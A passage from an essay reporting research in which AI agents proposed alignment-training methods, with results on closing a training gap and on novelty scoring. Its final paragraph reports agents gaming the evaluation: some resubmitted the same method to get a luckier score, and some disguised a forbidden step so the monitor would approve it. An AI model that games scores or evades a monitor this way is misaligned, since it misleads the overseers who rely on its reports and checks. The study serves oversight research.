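Claude Sonnet 5 also tried the method on a stronger model, testing more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 over about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training. The scores covered only the ten faults, and nobody has tested whether the gains last through a lot of further reinforcement learning.

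Much of this work looks like what a well-read researcher today would try next. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed one published technique, and for power seeking, 95% used another. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if another model rated it novel enough, which amounts to conditioning on that rating. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

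No existing person devised these methods, and the agents' instructions don't ask them to predict any person. If Marks and colleagues are right, the model is predicting the Assistant, but if training has built an agent, it isn't predicting anybody. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the tests score a method the same way whoever devised it. For the same reason, the results are useful without settling the question, at least for faults that tests can measure. This wouldn't hold for problems where people have to judge the answer by reading it, and Chen and colleagues limit their claims accordingly.

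The agents also sometimes tried to mislead those checking their work. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. In eight, it disguised a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. These are minor but real examples of an AI writing to influence its reader. None of the 39 was among the methods reported as best. The researchers could find them partly because the agents wrote out their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal cheating in this way.
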